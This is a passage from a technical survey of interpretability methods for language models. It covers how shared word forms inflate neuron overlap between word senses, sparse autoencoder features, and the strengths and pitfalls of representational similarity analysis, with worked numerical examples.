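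A sentence passed the meaning test if its paraphrase ranked among its three most similar candidates. At first, 85 percent of sentences passed. Removing the meaning centroid lowered this to 66 percent, while removing a random one lowered it only to 83 percent. Removing the meaning centroid left syntax accuracy at 85 percent, and removing the syntax centroid raised the pass rate on the meaning test to 90 percent.

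The separation was less clean on the measure based on neighbours, where removing syntax centroids reduced the similarity between paraphrases more than removing random ones did. The sentences were also short, at ten words or fewer. Even in the middle layers, the two centroids accounted for at most about 40 percent of a sentence vector's squared length. The rest may include information about the individual words, or aspects of syntax and meaning that a simple average misses.

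## How much overlap comes from shared words rather than shared meaning?

A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may just be detecting the word "bank". In April 2026, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much overlap arises this way in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, one word used in two senses activated more similar sets of neurons than two synonyms used in the same sense.

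### Separating words from senses

The design varies two things independently: whether two sentences contain the same word, and whether the words have the same sense. This gives four conditions, shown here with invented examples:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | SL: "bank" (lender), "bank" (lender) | PS: "bank" (lender), "bank" (riverside) |
| Different word | SYN: "bank" (lender), "lender" | CL: "bank" (lender), "violin" |

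For each pair of sentences, Ait Hou and Hwa compare the MLP activations at the word's position, mainly by cosine similarity. Suppose the average cosines are 0.60 for SL (same word, same sense), 0.50 for PS (same word, different sense), 0.35 for SYN (different word, same sense) and 0.20 for CL (different word, different sense). The average effect of sharing a word is then ((0.60 + 0.50) − (0.35 + 0.20))/2 = 0.275, and the average effect of sharing a sense is ((0.60 + 0.35) − (0.50 + 0.20))/2 = 0.125. The difference between the two effects, 0.15, equals PS − SYN, so comparing those two conditions is enough to find out which effect is larger.

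The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of American texts from the 1960s in which people labelled each word with its sense in the WordNet dictionary. Ait Hou and Hwa started with 494 nouns and verbs that had at least two well-attested senses. They dropped 31 very common verbs, such as "be" and "have", whose senses differ more in grammar than in meaning. They also dropped sentences shorter than 30 characters. This left 407 words with 5 to 15 sentences per sense. The two senses of each word are far apart in WordNet, so PS pairs should have little meaning in common.

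The comparison still favours word form somewhat, because two uses of "bank" share exactly the same word, while synonyms share a sense only approximately and often appear in different kinds of sentence. Only 251 of the 407 words had suitable synonyms, though changing a word's sense had about the same effect for words with and without them.

To follow the effect through the layers, Ait Hou and Hwa calculate a lexical contribution ratio. The simpler of its two versions is

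(PS − CL) / (SL − CL)

which is (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20) = 0.75 in the example. In other words, two uses of a word in different senses keep three quarters of the extra similarity that two uses in the same sense have over unrelated words. The main version also uses the synonym pairs, and it turns negative if synonyms are more alike than the two senses of one word. Ait Hou and Hwa report that both versions follow the same course through the layers.

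A ratio of differences between cosines has an advantage over a raw cosine when activations are anisotropic. In the simple model with a common mean of length |m| and specific parts of length s, the mean shrinks every such difference by the same factor, s²/(|m|² + s²), which cancels in the ratio.

### The word's influence fades after the first layer

In GPT-2, the main ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. But in ELECTRA, which reads the context on both sides of a word, it drops to 0.25 in the middle of the network and then rises to 0.54 by the end. In LLaMA-2-70B, it stays between roughly 0.35 and 0.45 through most of the 80 layers.

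Ait Hou and Hwa found the same ordering of the four conditions when they measured overlap without the cosine. They counted a neuron as active if its absolute activation was above the median for that sentence, then compared the sets of active neurons using the Jaccard index. Half of all neurons are active by this definition, so two random sets would have a Jaccard index of 0.33. The ordering was also the same for the outputs of attention heads.

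The result also does not depend on old texts. With Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, PS was significantly higher than SYN at every layer of GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B. GPT-2's ratio again fell with depth, but this time from 0.98 to 0.57, so the size of the ratio depends heavily on the choice of words and sentences.

Some overlap from shared words is inevitable because the vector that enters the first layer contains the word's token embedding, which is the same in every context. The network therefore starts with nearly identical input for two senses of the same word. To account for this, Ait Hou and Hwa calculate the same ratio for the token embeddings alone. They argue that if the MLP's ratio is higher, the network amplifies word identity rather than just passing it on.

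| Model | Token embeddings | First MLP layer | Lowest MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.821 | 0.836 | – |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.882 | 0.910 | – |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |

Six of the eight models meet this criterion in the first layer, but five of them by no more than 0.031. BERT and ELECTRA do not meet it at any layer. GPT-2 is below its baseline by the second layer, at 0.63, and by the sixth layer Pythia-12B and LLaMA-2-13B have fallen to 0.52 and 0.41. So there is evidence for amplification only in the first layer. After that, these networks mostly reduce the influence of word identity, as one would expect of models that use context to work out what a word means.

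Even the first-layer result is hard to interpret in the Pythia models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that their attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so the first layer's MLP activations depend only on the current token. The same spelling of "bank" therefore produces exactly the same activations, whatever the word means. If the ratio exceeds the baseline, the MLP must have changed how similar different words are, because it has no information about senses.

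### Which neurons distinguish the senses?

Ait Hou and Hwa next score each neuron on how well it separates a word's two senses. The sense selectivity index is

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / s

where μ_A and μ_B are the neuron's average activations for senses A and B, and s is its typical spread within a sense. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 and a spread of 0.8 scores 2.5. Neurons above 2 count as sense-selective and neurons below 0.5 as sense-blind. In the 12-layer models and GPT-2-Medium, fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in any layer are sense-selective.

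With so few sentences, some neurons will pass the threshold by chance. If activations were normally distributed and unrelated to sense, about 1.3 percent of neurons would score above 2 with five sentences per sense, and about 0.03 percent with ten. For the words with the fewest examples, most of the neurons listed as selective could therefore be there by chance.

In Pythia-1B, the first layer has the largest share of sense-selective neurons, at 1.8 percent, even though neurons in that layer receive no information about the context. They must be responding to differences in spelling. SemCor groups all forms of a word under one entry, and "arms" meaning weapons is nearly always plural, while "arm" meaning a limb often is not, so a neuron that detects the plural would look selective for weapons.

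The sense-blind group can also include both neurons that detect "bank" in either sense and neurons that ignore the word. With ten sentences per sense, a neuron unrelated to either sense has about a 72 percent chance of scoring below 0.5, so a low score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the neuron responds more to "bank" than to other words.

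Probes could identify a word's sense from the selective neurons with more than 90 percent accuracy, but did little better than guessing on the blind ones. The first result is close to circular, because the researchers had picked those neurons for separating the senses. The second is less so, because neurons that separate the senses weakly on their own could still do so well together. A hundred neurons that each score 0.3, with independent noise, would together score 0.3 × √100 = 3, enough to identify the sense about 93 percent of the time. The probe's failure suggests that the blind neurons do not hold such a spread-out signal, although a probe trained on about 20 sentences might miss one.

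Ait Hou and Hwa show that the contrast holds at other thresholds, but this does not address the circularity. Their ablation experiment, which they offer as causal validation, is better evidence because it measures the model's predictions on held-out sentences. For "bank", for example, they check whether the model favours words such as "loan" or words such as "river". GPT-2's predictions matched the correct sense 73 percent of the time. Removing the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the sense-blind neurons.

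In a further test on ten words, removing sense-selective neurons from one middle layer was 5 to 72 times more targeted at a single sense than removing sense-blind ones. The absolute effects were small, since removing about 150 neurons raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 3 points. For "bank", removing the sense-blind neurons made hardly any difference to either sense. If the model had relied on those neurons to detect the word, its predictions should have become worse for both senses. Either other neurons made up for the loss, or many of the removed neurons had little to do with the word.

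Distinguishing shared words from shared meaning is useful for editing a model's knowledge, where researchers try to alter one fact by changing a few weights, without affecting other facts. Filtering out the word-form signal made Ait Hou and Hwa's edits more selective (p = 0.002) and improved the identification of word senses.

### Removing word identity

Word identity seems to occupy few dimensions. Ait Hou and Hwa use pairs of synonyms to find the directions in MLP activation space that distinguish words with the same meaning, then remove the strongest. In GPT-2, removing 20 of the 3,072 dimensions lowered the average ratio by 37 percent, from 0.65 to 0.41. In Pythia-1B, removing 20 of 8,192 lowered it by 51 percent, from 0.59 to 0.29. The gap between PS and SYN shrank more, by 61 percent in GPT-2 and 66 percent in Pythia-1B.

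The published changes in similarity do not fit this result as printed. They show similarity rising for PS (two uses of one word) and falling for SYN (synonyms), which would widen the gap. If both signs are reversed, the sizes match the change in the gap almost exactly in five of the six cases. The reversed signs would also make more sense, since removing word identity should make two uses of one word less alike and synonyms more alike.

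Removing 50 dimensions reverses the gap in both models, making synonyms more similar than the two senses of one word. Ait Hou and Hwa take this to mean that the confound is gone. But the removed directions are the ones along which synonyms differ, so removing enough of them will make synonyms more similar almost by construction. The reversal could equally mean that the correction has also removed some of the sense information.

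Synonym pairs require sense labels or a dictionary, which are not always available. When the researchers used nearest neighbours among GPT-2's token embeddings instead, the resulting directions overlapped with the originals by 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.026 for random directions. The overlap is well above chance but too low for nearest neighbours to replace synonym pairs.

Studying attention heads is another way to separate word form from meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that some heads copy exact tokens from earlier in the text while others copy whole words by meaning. Without the token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

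In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) then used the weights of these heads to filter the residual stream of Llama-2-7b. They tested whether the vector for "Athens", minus "Greece", plus "China", was closest to the vector for "Beijing". Accuracy on such analogies was 47 percent with the raw vectors and 80 percent after filtering with the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads. The token-copying heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Accuracy remained high when the filters kept only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. A researcher who wants to compare "fairness" and "loyalty" could filter their vectors for meaning before comparing them, without first identifying everything to remove.

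### Word forms in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time, are meant to separate what neurons mix. Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether they also separate word senses. They counted a feature as active for a word if it fired on more than 30 percent of the sentences for at least one sense. They counted it as blending the senses if it fired for both with nearly the same strength. Between 18 and 36 percent of the active features blended the senses.

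A larger dictionary of features did not reduce the share. In GPT-2's first layer, the share was 32 percent with about 32,000 features and 33 percent with about 128,000. In the ninth layer, it rose from 18 to 22 percent. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues found a similar limit in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025). They used 1,112 pairs of sentences containing the same word, which had the same sense in half of the pairs, and checked whether the most active feature was the same in both sentences. Accuracy improved with dictionary size but levelled off at about 64 features per dimension.

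Minegishi and colleagues also found that the top feature differed between senses more often from about GPT-2's sixth layer onwards, which fits Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that word form has less influence in later layers. This measure needs a control, because an autoencoder that activates features at random gets a perfect score on it. Its top feature almost always differs, even between two uses of a word in the same sense.

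One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples is weaker evidence of overlap from shared words than it appears. Feature 5132 of a GPT-2 autoencoder is labelled "intensifying adjectives" on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, yet it fires for both senses of 232 unrelated words, or 57 percent of those tested. That is far too many for a detector of any particular word, and the feature may instead track something common to most of the sentences. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some track a token's position in the text or its part of speech, and others raise or lower the probability of many next tokens that start with the same letter. When the researchers removed these features' directions from a model's activations and trained a new autoencoder, far fewer such features appeared, so they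 are not just a side effect of training. A feature that tracks position or part of speech would not distinguish word senses, but it would not encode word form either.

The problem also affects concepts much broader than a word sense. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that earlier methods would label as "reasoning" because they are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. Worked solutions are also full of words such as "wait" and "let". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features with the largest difference in activation and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features. In the main models, between 23 and 66 of each hundred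 showed a large effect, meaning that their average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Ma and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to refute the reasoning label for 248 features that had passed the first test. For each feature, the model wrote texts that should activate it despite containing no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The test is severe, since the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and was shown which tokens activated the feature. The result would be more convincing with a positive control showing that the same procedure fails to refute a feature known to represent something abstract.

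Sparsity penalties give a mathematical reason to expect sparse autoencoders to capture cue words better than content that varies between texts. Suppose the activations for reasoning texts contain a shared cue of length 1 along one direction, plus a varying part of length 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions. The varying part then has a typical size of only 0.1 along each direction. Even with a perfect dictionary of directions, a common form of sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every feature's activation and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8, or 64 percent of its squared length. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that implies at most about 5 percent of the varying part's squared length survives on average. The main feature left is therefore the one for the cue word, even though the varying part was equally large in the original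 activations.

An easier check is to read a feature's strongest examples and ask whether a rule about wording would explain them. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this for 1,000 sampled features, with ten examples each. A feature counts as a concept only if one idea best explains at least six of its examples and no rule about tokens, names, fixed phrases or formatting explains them on its own.

### Is a word-form neuron a feature?

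If a neuron fires for every sense of "bank", we could describe it as failing to separate two concepts or as representing one feature, the word "bank", very well. The second description seems better when the network has a use for the word itself, for example to spell it, copy it or predict that "account" may follow.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched the OPT models for token-detecting neurons without using sense labels. They looked for neurons that fire at least 95 percent of the time when one of a few tokens is present and hardly ever otherwise. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351, all in the first half of the network. Most detected variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". A neuron that met this definition for "bank" would have to fire both when the word meant a lender and when it meant a riverside.

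For more than 80 percent of these neurons, the output vector points away from the tokens they detect. The "weather" neuron makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word and "weather" itself less likely. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model removes the current word from the residual stream as it prepares to predict the next one. This removal may partly explain why the lexical ratio falls with depth.

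Word-form neurons also recur when a model is retrained from a different random start. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared how neurons from five training runs fired on 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a close counterpart in the other runs, and the most common type among these fired for one particular word or part of a word. Most neurons of this type were in the first two layers. Their recurrence suggests that they are not accidents of training.

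Counting the neurons shared by the two senses of "bank" measures something real in the network, but it is a mistake to treat the senses as the features and conclude that a shared neuron has compressed two of them. Wilam avoids this mistake by using control prompts, which contain the same token outside its usual role, to subtract the response to the token before any comparison.

### Word form and superposition

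Ait Hou and Hwa do not deny that superposition occurs, but their ratio could not measure it. The ratio subtracts CL, the overlap between unrelated words with unrelated meanings, and superposition of unrelated features would appear in that overlap. If compression made every pair of unrelated words slightly more similar, CL would rise along with the overlap in the other conditions, and the ratio would hardly change.

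Ait Hou and Hwa's estimate that word form accounts for 57 percent of the overlap applies only to inputs with words that have several senses. When they corrected a polysemanticity score for word form, only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the GPT-2 neurons originally flagged as polysemantic changed category. About nine in ten still counted as polysemantic, which could be due to superposition, a rotated arrangement of features or any of the measurement problems that affect overlap counts.

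Word forms can also be in superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched Pythia models for neurons that detect 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Many neurons that seemed to detect one term almost perfectly also fired for a wide range of unrelated phrases when tested on more text. No single neuron reliably identified "social security", but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed. Each of the three also responded to other phrases, but not to the same ones. A language has far more common phrases than a layer has neurons, and phrases seldom interfere with each other because only one can end at any given token. The toy models predict superposition under these conditions.

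For a pair like "fairness" and "loyalty", the influence of word form depends on where the researcher measures. Ait Hou and Hwa measure at the word itself, where its identity has the most influence. In an average over 20 tokens, one shared word contributes a twentieth, although a shared template contributes much more. If the researcher takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, as Ma and colleagues do, a single shared word can determine the result.

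## What can representational similarity analysis show?

Overlap counts work only within one network, because a given neuron in one model has no counterpart in another. They also can't be used to compare a model with people's judgements. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing relations between items. If a model's activations and people's judgements both place "fairness" closer to "loyalty" than to "gardening", the two agree in that respect, whatever units each uses.

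*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method of that name (RSA) to connect brain measurements, behaviour and computational models. Testing a model directly against a brain scan requires deciding which unit of the model corresponds to which voxel. The same problem arises when comparing scans with electrode recordings, or one person or species with another. RSA avoids this problem by reducing each system to a table of dissimilarities between the same items and comparing the tables. Psychologists had long used similarity judgements to map how people organise concepts, and RSA extended this approach to brain activity.

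### From activations to a correlation

Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe four steps that follow the choice of items. A researcher estimates an activation vector for each item, calculates the dissimilarity of every pair, correlates the resulting table of dissimilarities with a second table, and tests the result. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, write that the table captures which distinctions between items a system emphasises and which it plays down.

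Suppose a layer with two neurons has the activation vectors (4, 1) for fairness, (4, 2) for loyalty, (1, 4) for gardening and (1, 6) for cooking. These four concepts form six pairs. The squared distance between fairness and gardening, for example, is (4 − 1)² + (1 − 4)² = 18. Suppose people also rate how different the concepts in each pair are on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Squared distance in the model | Rank | People's rating | Rank |
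|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness–loyalty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gardening–cooking | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Loyalty–gardening | 13 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness–gardening | 18 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Loyalty–cooking | 25 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Fairness–cooking | 34 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 6, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 6/(6 × 35) = 0.83.

Many studies use 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors instead of the squared distance. This measure is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 1 for no correlation and 2 for a perfect negative one. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that it can mislead when items barely activate the neurons. Two vectors of pure noise have a correlation near 0, so their dissimilarity is large, about 1, even though nothing distinguishes the items.

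### Why four concepts are too few

The correlation of 0.83 is weaker evidence than it appears because the six pairs are not independent observations. Each concept appears in three pairs, so one unusual activation vector affects half the table. The Mantel test accounts for this dependence by shuffling the concepts rather than individual pairs. The researcher keeps one table fixed, rearranges the concept labels of the other and recalculates the correlation.

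Four concepts have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings, including the original. In the example, four of them give a correlation of 0.83 or more, so the p-value is 4/24 = 0.17. Treating the pairs as independent would have given 0.03. The two tables match mainly in grouping the moral concepts together and the practical ones together. Eight of the 24 orderings preserve this grouping, and all eight give correlations of at least 0.43, while none of the other 16 exceeds 0.09.

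With four concepts there are only 24 orderings, so even a perfect match that no other ordering equals would have a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. Five concepts have 120 orderings and seven have 5,040, so adding a few concepts allows much smaller p-values. But shuffling tests only whether these two tables are related. To find out whether the result would hold for other concepts, researchers also resample the concepts many times and see how much the correlation varies.

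Tied ranks can bias the comparison between hypotheses. A simple hypothesis may predict only that pairs within a category are closer than pairs across categories, which gives many pairs the same rank. The usual Spearman formula favours such hypotheses, so van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a variant that gives the average correlation when ties are broken at random.

### Noise and cross-validated distances

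Noise makes concepts look further apart than they are. If the measured vectors are a + e and b + f, where e and f are unrelated errors, the squared distance between them is on average

|a − b|² + |e|² + |f|²

Noise in the estimated vectors would give two concepts a positive distance even if their true vectors were identical. If all concepts are equally noisy, every squared distance grows by the same amount and the order of the distances does not change. But a concept with fewer prompts has a larger error, which moves it away from all the rest. Errors that two concepts share, perhaps because their prompts mention the same settings, partly cancel and make those concepts look closer.

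Cross-validated distances remove the bias. The researcher divides the prompts into two independent halves, calculates the difference between the two concepts in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences:

(a₁ − b₁)·(a₂ − b₂)

The errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so their products average to zero, and the dot product of the two estimated differences averages to |a − b|². For example, if the true difference is (2, 0, 0) and the two halves give (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), each half alone gives a squared distance of 5, but their dot product is 4, the correct value. When the true distance is close to zero, some estimates will be negative. Van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping them, since replacing them with zeros would bring back the bias.

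In brain imaging, the noise comes partly from the scanner and from how researchers estimate the patterns. *Representational structure or task structure* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) showed that the dominant approach, estimating the patterns by regression, adds false structure to the similarity table. A language model normally has the same activations every time it processes the same text, so the noise comes from the choice of prompts. The two halves therefore need different prompts, and a template that appears in both will still affect the distances.

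Noise also limits how high the correlation between two tables can be. With several participants, researchers estimate this noise ceiling by correlating each person's table with two averages. The average of everyone else's tables gives a lower bound, and the average of all the tables gives an upper bound. If the ceiling is only about 0.40, a model's score of 0.38 is nearly as high as the noise allows.

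### Rotation and shared neurons

Suppose two neurons have the activations (5, 0) for fairness, (0, 5) for loyalty and (0, 0) for gardening. No neuron responds to both moral concepts. A rotation of the activation space can change these vectors to (3, 4), (−4, 3) and (0, 0), so that both neurons respond to both concepts. Before and after the rotation, the squared distance is 50 between fairness and loyalty and 25 between either of them and gardening. Because RSA compares layers by these distances, it gives the two layers a perfect score even though the moral concepts share neurons in only one of them.

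With any number of neurons, a rotation preserves the distances between vectors and their cosines, because it changes the direction of the difference between two vectors but not its length. The Pearson correlation can change, because it subtracts each vector's average across neurons, which depends on the axes. For fairness and loyalty in this example, 1 minus the correlation falls from 2 to 0 after the rotation. But with three or more neurons, many rotations leave these averages, and therefore the correlation, unchanged, so the Pearson version can't identify shared neurons either.

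A high score therefore means that two geometries agree, but it is not evidence that two concepts share particular neurons. RSA ignores individual units, which is an advantage when comparing a brain with a model because nobody knows how to match their units. Within one language model, the units don't need matching, and RSA leaves out the information about individual units needed to tell whether concepts share neurons.

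Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that RSA scores can stay nearly the same when neurons are organised differently. They trained 20 small networks normally to recognise handwritten digits. They trained another 20 with an extra term in the objective that pushed neurons with the same preferred digit towards similar responses, which turned them into specialists. Both groups were about 98.5 percent accurate, and their RSA scores against ordinary networks did not differ significantly (0.958 for the ordinary group and 0.961 for the specialised one). But a measure of how much the digits relied on the same neurons in one layer was lower in the specialised group (0.407 versus 0.463), as was accuracy on heavily blurred images (28 versus 32 percent).

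RSA can also miss differences in what two systems respond to. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) simulated two brain areas and varied how similarly they responded to properties of the stimuli, but the RSA scores stayed flat.

A low score also does not prove that two networks compute different things. A linear network with two layers of weights computes W₂W₁x from an input x. Multiplying its hidden activations by an invertible matrix M and undoing this in the next layer leaves the output unchanged, because W₂M⁻¹MW₁ = W₂W₁. But if M stretches some directions more than others, the distances between the hidden activations change. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examined such networks and reported that RSA scores between networks with the same function varied unpredictably unless constraints forced each network to have a unique similarity table. Even then, networks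 under different constraints did not match perfectly. Superposition can also lower scores.

### Concreteness in people and language models

Two similarity tables may agree because of a single broad property of the items. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models is implicitly driven by a Concreteness Effect* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) tested this for concreteness, which is how closely a word relates to sensory experience. For example, the word "table" is concrete and "justice" is abstract.

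Forty native German speakers saw groups of three nouns, drawn from a set of 40 German nouns, and chose the word in each group that was least like the other two. The 9,880 possible groups were divided among the participants, so each group was judged once. Any two words appear together in 38 groups, and their similarity was the share of these in which the participant picked the third word as the odd one out. With only 38 judgements per pair, the standard error of a typical similarity is about 0.08, which probably lowers all the correlations somewhat.

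The researchers compared this table with cosine distances between word vectors from five models. For BERT and GPT-2 they used the input embeddings, so the results do not show what these networks do with a word in context. They also asked the participants to rate each word's concreteness and built a table from the differences between the ratings.

To separate concreteness from other properties, they used partial correlations, which measure how closely two tables agree once the part that a third table can predict has been removed from both. With one control table z, the partial correlation between x and y is

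(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Iaia and colleagues controlled for word frequency, word length and similarity of spelling. The partial correlation between people's similarity judgements and concreteness was 0.53. For the models, the results were:

| Word vectors | Correlation with people's judgements | Partial correlation with concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.29 |
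| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The models' tables, except GPT-2's, are related to concreteness, as are people's judgements. These partial correlations do not show how much of the agreement between models and people depends on concreteness. For fastText, this can be roughly estimated by using 0.53 and 0.30 as the two correlations with concreteness. Controlling for concreteness would then lower the agreement from 0.51 to (0.51 − 0.53 × 0.30)/√((1 − 0.53²)(1 − 0.30²)) = 0.43, or by about 15 percent.

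Iaia and colleagues got a similar result by removing concreteness from the word vectors themselves. They trained a regression on several hundred words to predict the vectors from concreteness ratings, then subtracted its predictions from the vectors for the 40 nouns. The vectors' agreement with people fell by 20.6 percent on average. Removing frequency, length or spelling similarity changed it by less than 7.6 percent.

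Concreteness therefore matters more than the other properties tested, but about four fifths of the agreement remains without it. The researchers' conclusion that people and models agree only on concreteness is too strong. The choice of words also favoured concreteness. All 40 came from one cluster of related nouns, and the researchers deliberately included very concrete and very abstract ones while keeping word length within a narrow range. A property that hardly varies between words can't explain much of the variation in the distances between them.

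Partial correlation can remove only the effects of properties that a researcher has measured. Concreteness could easily explain the agreement in the four-concept example, since fairness and loyalty are abstract while gardening and cooking are concrete. A comparison of moral concepts therefore needs to include nonmoral abstract concepts, such as probability or grammar.

### A model's behaviour and its activations

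RSA can also test whether a model's answers reveal how its activations are arranged. *From Associations to Activations* did this for eight language models and 5,000 English nouns, using two tasks from psychology. In the forced-choice task, the model was given a cue and picked the two most closely related words from 16 candidates. It completed 313 trials per cue, enough for each of the other nouns to appear as a candidate once. In the free-association task, it responded to each cue 126 times, writing five words each time. Two cues counted as similar if they led to similar responses.

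The researchers then correlated these similarities with the centred cosines between the words' vectors in the residual stream. Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the vectors, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. They attribute the gap to the open vocabulary of free association, which spreads responses over so many words that two cues seldom share many. The correlation was higher for forced choice by about 0.30 for abstract categories such as feelings, but by only 0.13 for concrete ones such as animals. Moral concepts are abstract, so a study of them would have particular reason to use forced choice.

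The average similarities from the other seven models correlated with a model's own activations at 0.74, much more strongly than its own behaviour did. With centring, the study's regression explained 59 percent of the variance. The other models' similarities and two standard sets of word vectors accounted for 57 percentage points of this, and the model's own behaviour added only 2. Most of the predictable geometry is therefore common to many models, and forced choice adds a little that is specific to one.

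The choice of prompts also affects the correlation. The forced-choice correlation was 0.46 when the researchers took a word's vector from one of the task prompts, and 0.35 when they averaged it over 50 ordinary sentences. The study is correlational, so it does not show that the activations being compared cause the model's answers, and its tables do not show which neurons any two nouns share.

### Confounded items

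In the four-concept example, suppose the prompts are 10 words long for fairness, 11 for loyalty, 20 for gardening and 23 for cooking. A system that only counted words would have squared distances of 1 for fairness and loyalty, 9 for gardening and cooking, and 81, 100, 144 and 169 for the other pairs. These are in the same order as the model's distances, so the rank correlation is 1, even if the model ignores length and represents only meaning.

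In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed that two image classifiers can have a high RSA score while relying on different features. They added one pixel to each picture in a set with ten categories, at a position that depended on the category. Networks trained on these pictures relied entirely on the pixel, and their accuracy was close to chance without it. The researchers chose the pixel positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in a normal network. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two kinds of network was almost as high as between two normal ones. It was much lower when the positions had no relation to those distances.

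The same method worked in a comparison with real brains. Networks that relied on a small patch in each picture matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as normally trained networks did. For human brain scans, the researchers got the same result without copying the distances. They only placed the pixels for animate categories close together, with faces closer to each other than to bodies.

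This last experiment makes it more plausible that the problem occurs in ordinary data. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from aeroplanes in all three, so systems that use different properties may produce similar tables. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such confounds explain any published result. Their networks matched the normal ones only on pictures that contained the added pixel or patch, so testing on other pictures would have revealed the difference.

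A simple feature that dominates the distances can also make RSA a poor measure of how many features two networks share. Squared distances add up over orthogonal features, so a feature with activations three times as large contributes nine times as much. Let A, B and C be the contributions of three unrelated features to the squared distances, with equal variance before weighting. Networks with distances 9A + B and 9A + C would correlate at 81/82 ≈ 0.99, although they share only one of their two features. Networks with distances 9A + B and A + 9B represent the same two features but would correlate at only 18/82 ≈ 0.22. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared many small networks trained on various pairs of tasks and warns that RSA can mislead when some features drive the representation more than others.

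### The case for comparing geometries

Defenders of RSA consider it a strength that the method's results do not depend on which neurons carry the information. Dujmović and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen as arguing that a later stage of processing may depend on the geometry of a population's activity rather than on how the information is spread over neurons. Dujmović and colleagues accept this point but object that RSA also discards information about which properties of the items produced the geometry.

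A more philosophical defence is that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations. On this view, two systems with the same geometry represent the items in the same way by definition, whatever pixels or shapes they respond to. Dujmović and colleagues reply that two systems may match on one set of pictures and not on another, so a single score cannot establish that their representations are the same in general.

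They do not reject RSA, but recommend comparing measured tables with tables built from explicit hypotheses. Van den Bosch and colleagues likewise designed their software to test which of several candidate tables fits best. For moral concepts, the candidates could include prompt length, shared words, concreteness and moral similarity. In the four-concept example, prompt length would fit best, with a correlation of 1, compared with 0.83 for people's judgements. Adding long prompts about fairness and short ones about gardening would separate the two explanations, because prompt length and meaning would then predict different distances.

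## Can superposition hide features that two networks share?

Superposition can also cause the opposite error in comparisons between networks, by making two networks look different although they represent the same features. For example, a researcher who gets a low RSA score for two language models could wrongly conclude that they represent moral concepts by different properties.

### Why similarity depends on how features are arranged

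Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, study this error with a simple model. For each item, such as a sentence or a picture, a list z gives the values of n features. The network has m neurons, fewer than n, and their activations are

y = Az

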